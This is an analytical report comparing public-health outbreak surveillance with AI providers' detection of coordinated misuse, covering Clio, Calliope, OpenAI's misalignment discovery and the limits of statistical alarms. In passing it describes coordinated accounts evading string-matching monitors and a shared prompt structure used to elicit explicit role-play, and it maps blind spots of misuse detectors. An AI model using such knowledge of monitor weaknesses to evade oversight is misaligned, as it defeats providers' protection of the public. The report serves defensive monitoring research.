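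In manual checks of real conversations, reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster were doubtful or clearly did not belong there. The inaccurate summaries mostly came from long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, which matter most for detecting misuse.

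### What Anthropic found with Clio

Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks that Anthropic found with Clio and banned:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that automated accounts were producing spam.
- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for one such violation, and it acted because the accounts were coordinated.
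- Several accounts with a large amount of traffic were reselling access to Claude.

Tamkin and colleagues report that some of these accounts varied their text enough to evade simple string matching, but Clio grouped them by meaning. The spam network is the best evidence that this approach can find a campaign that a monitor checking one request at a time would miss. The resellers are weaker evidence, because high volume on a few accounts might have exposed them anyway. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so nobody can calculate a positive predictive value from these cases.

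Anthropic also used Clio when it expected trouble without knowing what form it would take. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. It used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts. In the months before the 2024 US election, it had Claude select conversations about US politics and voting, clustered them, and had staff review the clusters. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited.

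In both cases, Anthropic chose the subject before it looked for the harm. This makes a small campaign easier to see, because its conversations may be one in a million overall and one in a thousand of those about voting. But it only works when the provider can tell from a launch or an election where to look.

Clio can also find gaps in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for harmfulness, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. This method could catch a harm outside the classifiers' categories if the model rates individual conversations involving it as harmful.

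### What providers have built since

Anthropic's later systems use comparisons over time, but the comparisons it has described are mainly between individual accounts and typical ones. The hierarchical summaries that Sumers and colleagues developed usually cover one user in depth, to complement Clio's broad view. In a 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic adds that investigators look for spikes in an account's activity compared with typical use. This is a form of aberration detection, but it still examines one account at a time. Investigators also get leads from outside the company, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and open sources alongside its own detection tools.

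*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on finding unknown failures of its own models. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations and look for users who become frustrated or upset. The models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong, without a list of failures to look for, and group what they find into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour.

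The same signal is less useful for detecting misuse, because a fraudster who gets a good letter has no reason to be upset. The judges did find one likely scam, in which a user wanted a more persuasive message asking somebody for a gift card. They flagged it because they mistook the distress in the message for the user's own, and Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". Sheahan's comparison of failures between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is more relevant to surveillance. The reported differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A provider could use the same kind of test to compare themes in this week's conversations with last month's.

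Google researchers have focused on privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes a pipeline much like Clio's but with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one account or conversation. In one run, the pipeline produced about 4,000 narrow summaries and grouped them into about 70 themes.

*Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko et al., 2026) describes a newer Google system that does not use embeddings. A language model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each conversation, and the system counts the keywords. A model reads the most common ones and proposes topics, then assigns each conversation to one topic or to none. The system repeats this process within each topic to build a hierarchy.

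Calliope relies on common keywords, which makes new misuse harder to find. Words from forty accounts will not be among the most common in millions of conversations, although they might be within a narrow topic a few levels down. The conversations that fit no topic are more promising. Calliope puts them in a separate group and subdivides it, and a safety team could check whether that group is growing. Cohen and colleagues evaluated how coherent the groups were and how well their descriptions fitted, but did not test whether the system could detect a new one.

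Other researchers have reused Clio's method with much coarser clusters. *TraceDance* (2026) divided 20,000 sessions with AI agents into only 20 clusters by subject and 20 by type of task. Clusters that average a thousand sessions are useful for an overview, but almost any misuse campaign would be too small a share of one to stand out.

Brown and colleagues' monitor comes closer to detection because it compares requests across accounts as they arrive. But it starts with individual requests that look suspicious, not with evidence that a group is new. No provider appears to have published a system that, like MUSES, learns a new category from the text and then tests whether that category has grown more than chance would explain.

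### Grouping conversations and testing for growth

| | MUSES | Clio, as published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Short complaints typed by nurses | Summaries written by a model |
| Categories | 25 old topics and 25 that differ from them | Up to many thousands of clusters |
| Expected count | Average of the previous 28 days | None |
| Groups searched | Hospital, hours, age and sex | Whatever an analyst selects |
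| Output | Clusters ranked by how unusual they are | A map and a hierarchy to explore |

An analyst using Clio can sort clusters by growth rate, but the ranking is hard to interpret without a statistical test. Suppose a provider has 5,000 clusters with about 100 accounts each, and nothing has changed since last week. If the accounts act independently, the difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of about 14. The fastest-growing cluster would still appear to have grown by about 50%.

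Clio summarizes a long conversation in a sentence, and its embeddings can group requests that use different words or languages, which MUSES cannot do reliably. A system that combined the two would use summaries and embeddings to form the categories, and a scan statistic to test them.

### What joining them would require

First, categories need to stay the same from week to week. If a provider reruns k-means every week, the boundaries between clusters move, and a cluster may seem to grow because it now includes conversations that were previously assigned to a neighbouring cluster. The provider could instead keep last month's cluster centres fixed, like the static topics in MUSES, and form new clusters only from conversations that are far from all the fixed centres.

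Fixed cluster centres become outdated and need updating. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) describes one way to do this for customer complaints. When two clusters in the same service group have a cosine similarity above 0.92 (1 means their embeddings point in the same direction), a language model decides whether to merge them. Clusters with few complaints and none in the past 30 days become candidates for removal. A surveillance system would also have to recalculate past counts after each merger, or the merged cluster would appear to have grown suddenly.

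This arrangement would still miss the rental fraudsters, because their letters lie close to the centre of an existing cluster. To find them, the provider would have to divide the rental cluster into smaller ones and test whether its composition had changed. Doing this for every cluster would multiply the tests and therefore the false alarms.

The provider also needs historical data for each new cluster. To learn how many landlords mentioned being abroad last month, it must still have last month's conversations, or at least their summaries or embeddings. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, which is barely enough for a 28-day baseline like the one in MUSES.

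OpenAI promises some API customers that it will keep no prompts or responses. Until recently, its safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to identify patterns across related interactions without showing the content to OpenAI staff. Axios reports that the system sends OpenAI a "narrowly defined" safety signal. If that signal covers only harms that OpenAI has listed beforehand, it will miss new ones, as a fixed set of syndromes does.

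The alarm limit must be set carefully because the system chooses its categories after seeing the data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting the limit to control false alarms in a reference period. But an algorithm that forms clusters from this week's conversations will find groups that are larger this week than before. Randomising the dates after forming the clusters, as a scan statistic does, corrects for searching many groups but not for having formed them from this week's data.

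One solution is to repeat the clustering on each randomised dataset, but this would be slow. A faster one is to split the accounts at random, form clusters from one half, and count conversations in the other. A cluster that exists only because of a coincidence in the first half should not show any growth in the second. However, counting conversations from only half the accounts weakens the signal. In the rental example, the score for letters from owners abroad would fall from 58.9 to about 29, which is still high, but a smaller campaign might no longer stand out.

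A statistical test cannot distinguish a campaign from benign coordination, such as students working to the same homework deadline. In Khilar's simple model, if a service has 1,000 innocent groups a week and tolerates one false alarm every 20 weeks, a campaign must look more unusual than all but one in 20,000 innocent groups to be flagged. The figure is only illustrative, because the model assumes that groups behave independently and Khilar's own data contradicted this. A person or a language model would still have to read each new cluster and decide whether it looks harmful. Feedback like that in New York could keep familiar innocent clusters from being flagged again. Anthropic already has staff review suspicious clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues say the company takes no automatic action based on Clio alone.

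### Rare behaviour

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. They also warn that k-means can handle unusual topics badly. It must assign every conversation to a cluster, so a few strange ones may be grouped with the ordinary conversations they most resemble.

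Sampling makes this worse. The forty fraudsters produce about 480 conversations in a week. If the service handles 50 million conversations that week and Clio processes a sample of one million, the sample will include about ten of the fraudsters' conversations. With 10,000 clusters, the average cluster contains 100 conversations, so those ten would probably be a small part of a cluster about rentals, and the cluster's title would not mention them.

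MUSES can detect much smaller groups because it processes every complaint and compares short periods at single hospitals, where the expected count of an unusual complaint is close to zero. One of its clusters consisted of nine people who had drunk tainted coffee, and the lead-paint cluster had five. A provider could get a similar benefit by processing all its traffic and scanning small groups, such as accounts opened in the same week. Neither method helps with a single request about a nerve agent, so single-request monitors are still needed.

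## How well has syndromic surveillance performed when tested?

In New York City, syndromic surveillance has been good at detecting the start of seasonal epidemics but poor at finding local outbreaks. Daily scans of laboratory-confirmed cases in the city caught two local outbreaks early, though a similar scan did badly in other states. In simulated anthrax attacks, health departments usually had to accept frequent false alarms for syndromic surveillance to detect the attack before a doctor's routine blood test did.

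### What a useful system has to do

An early alarm is of little use unless somebody acts on it in time, so Buehler and colleagues' evaluation framework measures timeliness from people's exposure to a disease until health officials intervene. It splits this period into steps, including the first symptoms, the visit to a doctor, the transfer of data, the alarm and the investigation. If a health department gets its data two days sooner but takes two days longer to investigate, it intervenes no earlier.

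To measure its detection rate, a department needs a list of outbreaks from another source. Buehler and colleagues recommend recording how every known outbreak came to light, including those a doctor reported by telephone. They also suggest capture-recapture, which estimates the total from two independent lists. Suppose surveillance finds 20 outbreaks and doctors report 15, with five on both lists. Surveillance found a third of the doctors' outbreaks, so it probably found a third of all outbreaks, which puts the total at about 60.

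An AI provider could try this by comparing the campaigns it found itself with those that outsiders reported. But careless operators are easier for everyone to find, so the two lists would overlap too much and the estimated detection rate would be too high.

The framework counts a system as useful if it contributes to early detection that leads to an effective intervention. It separates the fixed cost of running the system from the burden of alarms, which includes staff time, needless anxiety, and real outbreaks that a department ignores after too many false alarms. New York's health department estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year, including routine follow-up but not development, according to Michael Stoto's 2005 essay *Syndromic Surveillance* in Issues in Science and Technology.

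### Emergency-room alarms in New York

New York City's emergency-room surveillance system raised 236 alarms about vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Balter, Weiss and colleagues reviewed all of them in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*. Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 came during the yearly norovirus and rotavirus outbreaks. The other 138 alarms were for particular hospitals or zip codes, and investigators linked none of these to an outbreak.

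The health department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness in the same period, and the emergency-room system detected none of them. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a system that detected even 10% of such outbreaks would have had about a 0.6% chance of missing all 49.

In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency room. In two others, many patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients did go to the city's emergency rooms. Some went to hospitals outside the surveillance system, and some came over several days or weeks. Some came as a group, and a nurse logged them under a phrase such as "school incident", which the software could not assign to a syndrome.

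A better algorithm might have caught some of these 11, but it would also have raised many more alarms. In one outbreak, 65 children from a single school went to a hospital outside the system. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and reran the daily analysis, which found six diarrhoea cases in the school's zip code against 0.2 expected. This was highly significant, but they still doubt that anyone would have investigated, because an excess of six was not unusual among the local alarms. Analysing school-age children separately gave stronger alarms, and combining vomiting with diarrhoea would have suited this outbreak better. But when they simulated separate analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, these added 296 alarms a year to the roughly 86 the city had been getting.

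*Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals* (Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues) reports similar results for all the syndromes the city monitored. The department investigated more than 40 local alarms in 2002 and 2003 and could not conclusively identify any of them as an outbreak.

They also traced one missed outbreak in detail. In December 2002, about 80 residents of a nursing home had stomach illness, and the home reported sending 15 of them to one participating hospital. The hospital's records showed that some had arrived a day or two later than reported, and that two had come with heart trouble or fainting. For the rest, the hospital had entered the ambulance service's call type, such as "sick" or "multiple casualty incident", instead of the patients' complaints, so the surveillance system received nothing about vomiting or diarrhoea.

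Some of the local alarms may still have been real, since emergency-room doctors rarely test for the cause of a stomach illness and the department had written records for only 20 of the 236 gastrointestinal alarms. But the department could not use the local alarms to find outbreaks. Kulldorff's 2005 test of the scan statistic produced more favourable results partly because it counted a local alarm as a success if a citywide outbreak followed.

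The citywide alarms were more useful, though their benefit is uncertain. A series of them began on 27 October 2002, and on 13 November the department alerted doctors to norovirus. By mid-January it had received reports of 66 outbreaks, mostly in nursing homes and other care facilities, with about 1,700 patients. But stool samples from before the first citywide alarm already contained a virus of the same family, and the department could do little except recommend handwashing and staying at home. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether such alerts had any effect.

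### Scanning confirmed cases

New York later applied the scan statistic to diseases that laboratories had already identified. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) describes daily scans for 35 diseases. The scans raised an alarm for any cluster so strong that chance would produce one like it less than once in 100 days.

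On Friday 17 July 2015, the scan flagged eight cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caught from contaminated water droplets, in the South Bronx. Staff independently noticed an increase three days later, on the Monday after the weekend, and a hospital nurse called about it on Tuesday. The cluster grew into the second-largest US outbreak of Legionnaires' disease caught outside hospitals, and investigators traced it to a cooling tower.

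The scan made more difference in a 2014 Brooklyn outbreak of shigellosis, a bacterial diarrhoea. The department does not routinely investigate single cases of this disease, so it was unlikely to notice the cluster without the scan. The scan flagged nine cases about two weeks after the outbreak began, and staff started visiting schools and daycare centres to teach handwashing.

Clusters are easier to spot among confirmed cases because there are so few cases. New York had 434 cases of Legionnaires' disease a year, or about ten citywide in an average eight-day period, so eight in one neighbourhood stood out. The emergency-room system's expected count of vomiting patients was 1,487 over two days in February 2004. Eight more would have raised the citywide count by about 0.5%.

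The scans raised 28 alarms in a year, which staff considered a reasonable number to investigate. Greene and colleagues don't report how many were real outbreaks. One alarm, for a group of giardiasis cases, reached the highest significance the test could produce, but the patients were six members of one household who had caught the parasite abroad.

The success with Legionnaires' disease may not carry over to other places. Edens, Alden and colleagues (2019), in *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015*, simulated daily scans in parts or all of ten states. The scans gave 39 alarms, and none matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments had found by other means. More than half of those clusters were impossible to find with these settings, mostly because patients had caught the disease while travelling and the scan used their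 home addresses. The typical cluster also had only two cases. Edens and colleagues could not investigate the 39 alarms, so some may have been real clusters that health departments missed. They suggest the scan works best in dense cities with many cases. New Jersey's results fall in between. Gleason and Ross (2022), in *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey*, report that a similar system found three community clusters, along with smaller ones for which investigators found no common source.

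For an AI provider, the closest equivalent of a confirmed case is a request that a single-request monitor has already flagged. Scanning only flagged requests would make a small group of related accounts much easier to see, just as eight cases of Legionnaires' disease were easier to see among confirmed cases. But it would not help find the forty rental fraudsters, because no monitor would flag their letters. To find them, the provider has to search ordinary traffic, which is comparable to the data on which New York's results were worst.

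### Simulated anthrax attacks

Bioterrorism is so rare that researchers test syndromic surveillance with simulated attacks. In *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance*, Nordin, Goodman and colleagues (2005) simulated a release of anthrax spores into the ventilation of the Mall of America in Minnesota. They added the resulting patients to a year of respiratory visits at a group of clinics that treated about 9% of the area's population. They then ran the clinics' actual surveillance system on the combined data, simulating 1,000 attacks at each level of severity.

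When 40% of the day's visitors fell ill, the system detected every attack by the eighth day. At 20%, it detected 93% of attacks, with a limit that allowed about four false alarms a year. At 4%, it detected only 5.7%, and even those detections may have been coincidental false alarms, because a system with four false alarms a year has roughly a 10% chance of producing one in any ten-day period.

Detection also depended on the season and the day of the week. When 16% of visitors became ill, the system detected 87% of attacks in summer but only 53% in winter, when coughs are common. It detected every attack on a Saturday or Sunday but only 35% of those on a Tuesday. Extra patients stood out more when their numbers peaked at a weekend, because most of the clinics are closed then. An attacker who knew this could time an attack to make detection less likely.

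Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer (2005), in *Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks*, roughly estimated how soon a doctor would recognise anthrax, which Nordin and colleagues did not simulate. If 15% of visitors and staff fell ill, there would be about 19,000 cases, and a doctor could have diagnosed at least one by the fourth day. The surveillance system had a 20% chance of raising an alarm by then.

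In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) simulated detection by surveillance and by doctors. They modelled the release of anthrax spores near Norfolk, Virginia, and added the simulated patients to real clinic records. In the model, doctors discovered the outbreak through a positive blood culture, on average about four days after the release. The table gives the share of simulated attacks that surveillance detected first.

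| Average number infected | With one false alarm every 10 days | With one false alarm every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | 59% | 28% |
| 31,000 | 55% | 24% |
| 15,000 | 51% | 19% |

The average gain was about a day with the looser limit and eight hours with the stricter one. The looser limit looks better than it is because the simulation appears to count a false alarm soon after an attack as an early detection. That limit allows one false alarm every ten days, so there is roughly a one-in-four chance of one in the first three days after an attack. In at least a tenth of the simulations with that limit, the alarm came on the day of the release, when almost nobody would have had symptoms.

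### Past outbreaks and recent evaluations

Results from tests on real outbreaks can look much better than New York's. The Issues in Science and Technology essay describes a comparison in which four research teams searched 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas. A separate group had identified 15 outbreaks in the data without telling the teams. When the teams were allowed one false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best method found all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically found six of the seven gastrointestinal ones.

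The difference probably comes from how each study chose its outbreaks. The separate group looked for outbreaks in the data, which would leave out any that weren't visible there. Balter and colleagues started from outbreaks that doctors, schools and others had reported, most of which had little effect on emergency rooms. An AI provider that tests a detector only on campaigns visible in its aggregate traffic would similarly overestimate how well the detector works.

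Newer reviews are still inconclusive. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, a recent meta-analysis, concludes that such systems rarely raise an alarm when nothing is happening, but that they miss some events and have low positive predictive value. It also found that results varied greatly between diseases and types of system, so its averages are a poor guide to any particular disease or system.

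*Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* found that every study it reviewed reported that syndromic surveillance could give early warning. Most did not say whether anyone had used the warnings at the time. The exception was a school-absence system that prompted 85 calls from public health staff and reportedly prevented 67 clusters of illness, although it is hard to know how many clusters would have occurred without the calls.

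*A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* (2024) describes the recent test most relevant to detecting new kinds of misuse. The system extracts up to 79 findings from doctors' full reports rather than relying on short complaints. It estimates how many patients have each of four known viruses, then calculates how probable the day's findings would be if those viruses and other familiar conditions caused all of them. A day counts as unusual if its findings are less probable than those of at least 99% of the previous 60 days, and a run of unusual days suggests a new disease.

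In a year of records from five Pennsylvania hospitals, the software flagged what was very likely an outbreak of enterovirus D68, a virus it had no model for. This supports the idea of using detailed text to find something unfamiliar, but one outbreak that the researchers identified in retrospect is not enough to establish a detection rate.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a campaign is active in 50 of 1,000 weeks, and a provider's detector catches 90% of those weeks and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other 950. The detector gives 45 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are correct.

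If a campaign is active in only one week in 200, five of the 1,000 weeks have one. The same detector then gives, on average, 4.5 correct alarms and 19.9 false ones, so about 18% of its alarms are correct.

In the second case, a higher detection rate would barely help. Even if the detector caught every campaign, only 20% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 69%. This is why scanning a few confirmed cases can be more productive than scanning a large amount of vague data, even though the vague data arrive sooner.

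A provider could also wait for a second alarm. If the campaign lasts for both weeks and errors in one week are independent of errors in the next, two alarms in a row would be right about 91% of the time. But waiting delays the response by a week and misses more campaigns. It also improves accuracy less than this calculation implies, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there a week later.

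Health departments face this choice regularly. New York's staff often wait to see whether an alarm continues the next day when they have too little information to start an investigation. Balter and colleagues point out that waiting gives up the system's theoretical speed advantage. A one-day wait would cancel the entire average gain in speed in Buckeridge and colleagues' simulations.

### What happens after an alarm

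In New York, an analyst and a doctor first decide whether to investigate an alarm. They check the list of patients for duplicates and typing errors, and look for similarities in age, address and complaint. They then call the hospital to ask whether staff have noticed anything unusual, and check whether ambulance calls or medicine sales have risen too. If they are still concerned, they ask for that day's records up to noon. In the early 2000s, eight hospitals could send these electronically. The others photocopied their logbooks, blacked out the names and faxed the pages.

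For the most worrying alarms, staff read medical charts, telephone patients or go to the hospital. In March 2003, during the international outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, 23 people with fever came to two hospitals in a mostly Asian neighbourhood. The system had predicted about seven. A health department doctor tried to call 16 patients and interviewed five. All five were improving and none reported travelling to Asia, though one had come to the hospital because of news reports about SARS. Staff also spent two days at one of the hospitals reviewing records and interviewing families. They found no sign of SARS and never learned what had caused the alarm.

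Investigators may not find an outbreak's cause in time to act on it. After a citywide alarm in February 2004, the department sent clinics enough kits to test 20 children. It got samples from ten, but many were inadequate, and only five were tested for viruses. Four contained norovirus, but the results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alarm.

An AI provider would have to do comparable work. The right-hand column of the table is a suggestion based on what providers can see.

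| New York's health department | An AI provider |
|---|---|
| Check for duplicate patients and coding errors | Check for duplicate logs, a changed classifier or a product launch |
| Compare ages, addresses and complaints | Compare sign-up dates, payment details and wording |
| Look at ambulance calls and medicine sales | Look at abuse reports and tips from other companies |
| Call the hospital | Ask the company whose application sent the requests |
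| Read charts and interview patients | Read conversations |
| Test samples | No equivalent |

The provider can still read stored conversations after an alarm, whereas a health department's patients have usually gone home by then. A language model could also do much of the first reading. But neither a health department nor a provider can tell from a count which cases are the extra ones. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay's example, a hospital has 55 patients with flu symptoms instead of the usual 50, and investigators have to look into all 55. In the rental example, the provider would have to review a hundred accounts to find forty fraudsters. At 20 minutes per account, that would take about 33 hours, and a false alarm of the same size in September would take as long.

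### The dispute over its value

Sceptics argue that syndromic surveillance is useful only for a narrow range of outbreaks, because small ones don't stand out and large ones are obvious without it. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology supports this with a simulation of flu symptoms at a typical city hospital. Even outside flu season, nine extra patients over two days, or three times the daily average, gave only about a 50% chance of an alarm. New York's 49 missed outbreaks support the claim that small outbreaks don't stand out, and Buckeridge and colleagues' average gain of eight hours supports the claim that large ones are obvious anyway. Nordin and colleagues cite Arthur Reingold's 2003 article *If syndromic surveillance is the answer, what is the question?* as an early call for more evaluation.

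Some defenders of syndromic surveillance expected faster detection than these tests found. Dembek, Cochrane and Pavlin (2004) wrote in *Syndromic Surveillance* that a fully working hospital system should identify a substantial increase within 12 to 24 hours of receiving the data. This may be true, but that estimate excludes the days before enough people are ill to cause one.

A stronger defence is that syndromic surveillance has uses besides detecting attacks early. The citywide alarms in New York showed when norovirus and flu seasons were starting. Germany's public health institute added gastrointestinal infections to its automated emergency-room reports in December 2023. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* describes the system as a faster and less laborious complement to laboratory reports, mainly for following trends. A provider could likewise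 use population-level surveillance to follow a campaign it already knows about, for example to see whether banned operators have returned with new accounts.

Defenders of syndromic surveillance also value the reassurance it can provide. New York used the absence of a citywide increase to rule out mass illness after the anthrax letters of 2001 and during the 2004 Republican convention. How much reassurance a system provides depends on its detection rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misuse campaign is active this week. If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If the detection rate is only 20%, it falls to about 4%, which is little reassurance. In the SARS investigation, interviews and medical records provided the reassurance after the surveillance system had raised an alarm.

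Surveillance is also more useful where other ways of detecting outbreaks are slow. May and colleagues describe a simple system in Uganda that compared clinics' malaria counts with counts from past years and detected two outbreaks more than two weeks before cases began to peak. A reporting network in the Peruvian navy identified more than 31 outbreaks, some at remote bases where news of an outbreak might otherwise have arrived very late or not at all.

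Misuse of AI models may resemble outbreaks at the remote bases more than those in New York. A large outbreak in a city soon fills doctors' waiting rooms, so surveillance has only a few days to detect it first. People who lose a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist may report it to the police or their bank, but they have no reason to know that a language model wrote the letters. A detector that needs two weeks to find such a campaign would be too slow for anthrax but might still find it well before anyone else. The sceptics' other objection, that small outbreaks are hard to detect, applies fully to AI providers, since a campaign of forty accounts is as easy to miss among millions as a school outbreak is in a city's emergency rooms.

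## Why have outbreak-detection systems failed, and which lessons carry over?

Many outbreak-detection systems have failed for reasons that a better statistical test would not have fixed. Google Flu Trends relied on web searches whose link to flu changed. BioWatch, a US system for detecting biological attacks, raised 149 alarms, none of them caused by an attack. In early 2020, US testing rules excluded most of the patients whose tests could have shown that COVID-19 was already spreading locally. The table lists five causes of failure and the cases that best illustrate them.

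| Cause | Clearest case |
|---|---|
| The system measures a stand-in for disease, and the link between the two changes | Google Flu Trends, 2009 and 2012–13 |
| People have little reason to trust the alarms | BioWatch, from 2003 |
| The definition of a case excludes the new event | COVID-19 in China and the US |
| The information does not reach someone who can act | Canada's outbreak-warning network, 2019 |
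| Nobody is left to notice and report something odd | West Nile virus and anthrax, where people did notice |

### Google Flu Trends misses a pandemic

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu symptoms, one to two weeks before the CDC published its figures. It compared the weekly counts of the 50 million most common US searches with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 searches that matched best. These searches were a proxy for doctor visits, meaning an easily measured substitute for something harder to measure.

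A new flu strain, H1N1, reached the US in the spring of 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that Google's estimate of the extra illness in that first wave was about 3% of the official figure. In New York City, flu symptoms accounted for 14.3% of emergency-room visits in the worst week, while Google's estimate for New York State never exceeded 1.4%.

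*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by Google and CDC staff, explains part of the error. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. In earlier winters, both had risen and fallen with flu. In 2009, people searched for complications much less than that pattern predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to match the official figures. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they catch flu in warm weather.

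The way Google chose the searches made this kind of error likely. Among 50 million searches, some will match flu figures only because they are popular in winter, and those can't help detect an outbreak in May. Google's engineers noticed and removed searches about high-school basketball, but less obvious seasonal searches may have remained.

A safety team that trains a detector on past campaigns could make the same mistake. If most of those campaigns used new accounts bought from one reseller, the detector may learn to find that reseller's accounts. It would then miss a campaign that uses stolen API keys, just as Google's model missed a flu outbreak that came in spring.

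### Too high for two years

In September 2009, Google refitted the model with data from the pandemic. The new version's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, compared with 0.29 for the old version's, but this was not a real test because Google had used that wave to build the new version. The new version also followed the autumn wave well nationally, although its estimates for New York City peaked three weeks early.

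The new version overestimated illness instead. In the 2012–13 season, its estimate of extra illness was 2.7 times the CDC's measurement nationally and about three times the health department's in New York. It put the start of the national season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google recalibrated the model again for the next season (*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*) and stopped publishing estimates in 2015 (*Social media*, an overview of newer surveillance tools).

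Olson and colleagues suggest that news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. This probably contributed to the errors in 2012–13, but it can't easily explain errors that lasted two years. Changes to the search engine are another plausible cause. Google announced in 2011 that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and announced in early 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have prompted flu searches that people would not otherwise have made. Outsiders could not check this properly because Google never published the full list of searches in the model.

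AI providers change their products often, and those changes affect what people ask for. Suppose that in a normal week 600 accounts ask for a rental letter in English and 60 ask for one in another language. The provider then adds a button that translates any finished letter, and a tenth of the English-language users click it. The foreign-language count doubles to 120, a bigger increase than the 40 fraudsters caused. A new model that refuses some requests could instead lower a count, because users may rephrase those requests in ways that move them to another category.

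A provider can test whether a new feature caused a rise in the count by withholding the feature from a random 5% of accounts. If the count rises among those accounts too, the feature is not the cause. The provider can also run a new classifier on stored conversations, so that the baseline and the current count use the same definition. The team that runs the detector has to receive the release schedule and use it. Google knew when its search engine had changed, but its flu estimates were still wrong for two years.

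The CDC's weekly figures exposed the errors in Google Flu Trends, and Google could refit the model to those figures. AI providers have no comparable count of misuse campaigns, so a detector could become less accurate for years without anyone noticing. Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations to check whether the categories still mean what they used to, but this would not show how many campaigns the detector misses, because small campaigns would rarely appear in the sample.

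### A misleading measure of success

Cook and colleagues concluded that both versions of the model had performed well before and during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues disagreed, largely because they thought correlation was the wrong measure. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, but it doesn't measure whether they are close in size. If the true weekly counts are 10, 20 and 40 and a system estimates 1, 1.5 and 2.5, the correlation is perfect even though the system has missed most of the cases. Google's estimates for New York were similar, rising by only 0.05 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the city's own data.

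The two teams also calculated very different correlations for the same wave. Cook and colleagues got 0.29 for the original model nationally, while Olson and colleagues' figure corresponds to about 0.95. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage around the beginning of May. Searches and doctor visits probably both jumped in those weeks, and two such points alone can produce a high correlation.

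Olson and colleagues recommend checking a system's estimates of an epidemic's start, peak and total size. They also compared Flu Trends with New York's emergency-room surveillance, which had a delay of only about a day and recorded the pandemic clearly. Even forecasts made from weeks-old CDC figures had smaller errors than Flu Trends. But combining those figures with Flu Trends gave less than half the average error of Flu Trends alone, so the searches did contain useful information.

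A provider should likewise compare a new detector with the simplest alternative, such as a list of accounts that share a payment card with a banned account. The detector adds little if it finds the same campaigns no sooner than the alternative does.

### BioWatch and its 149 alarms

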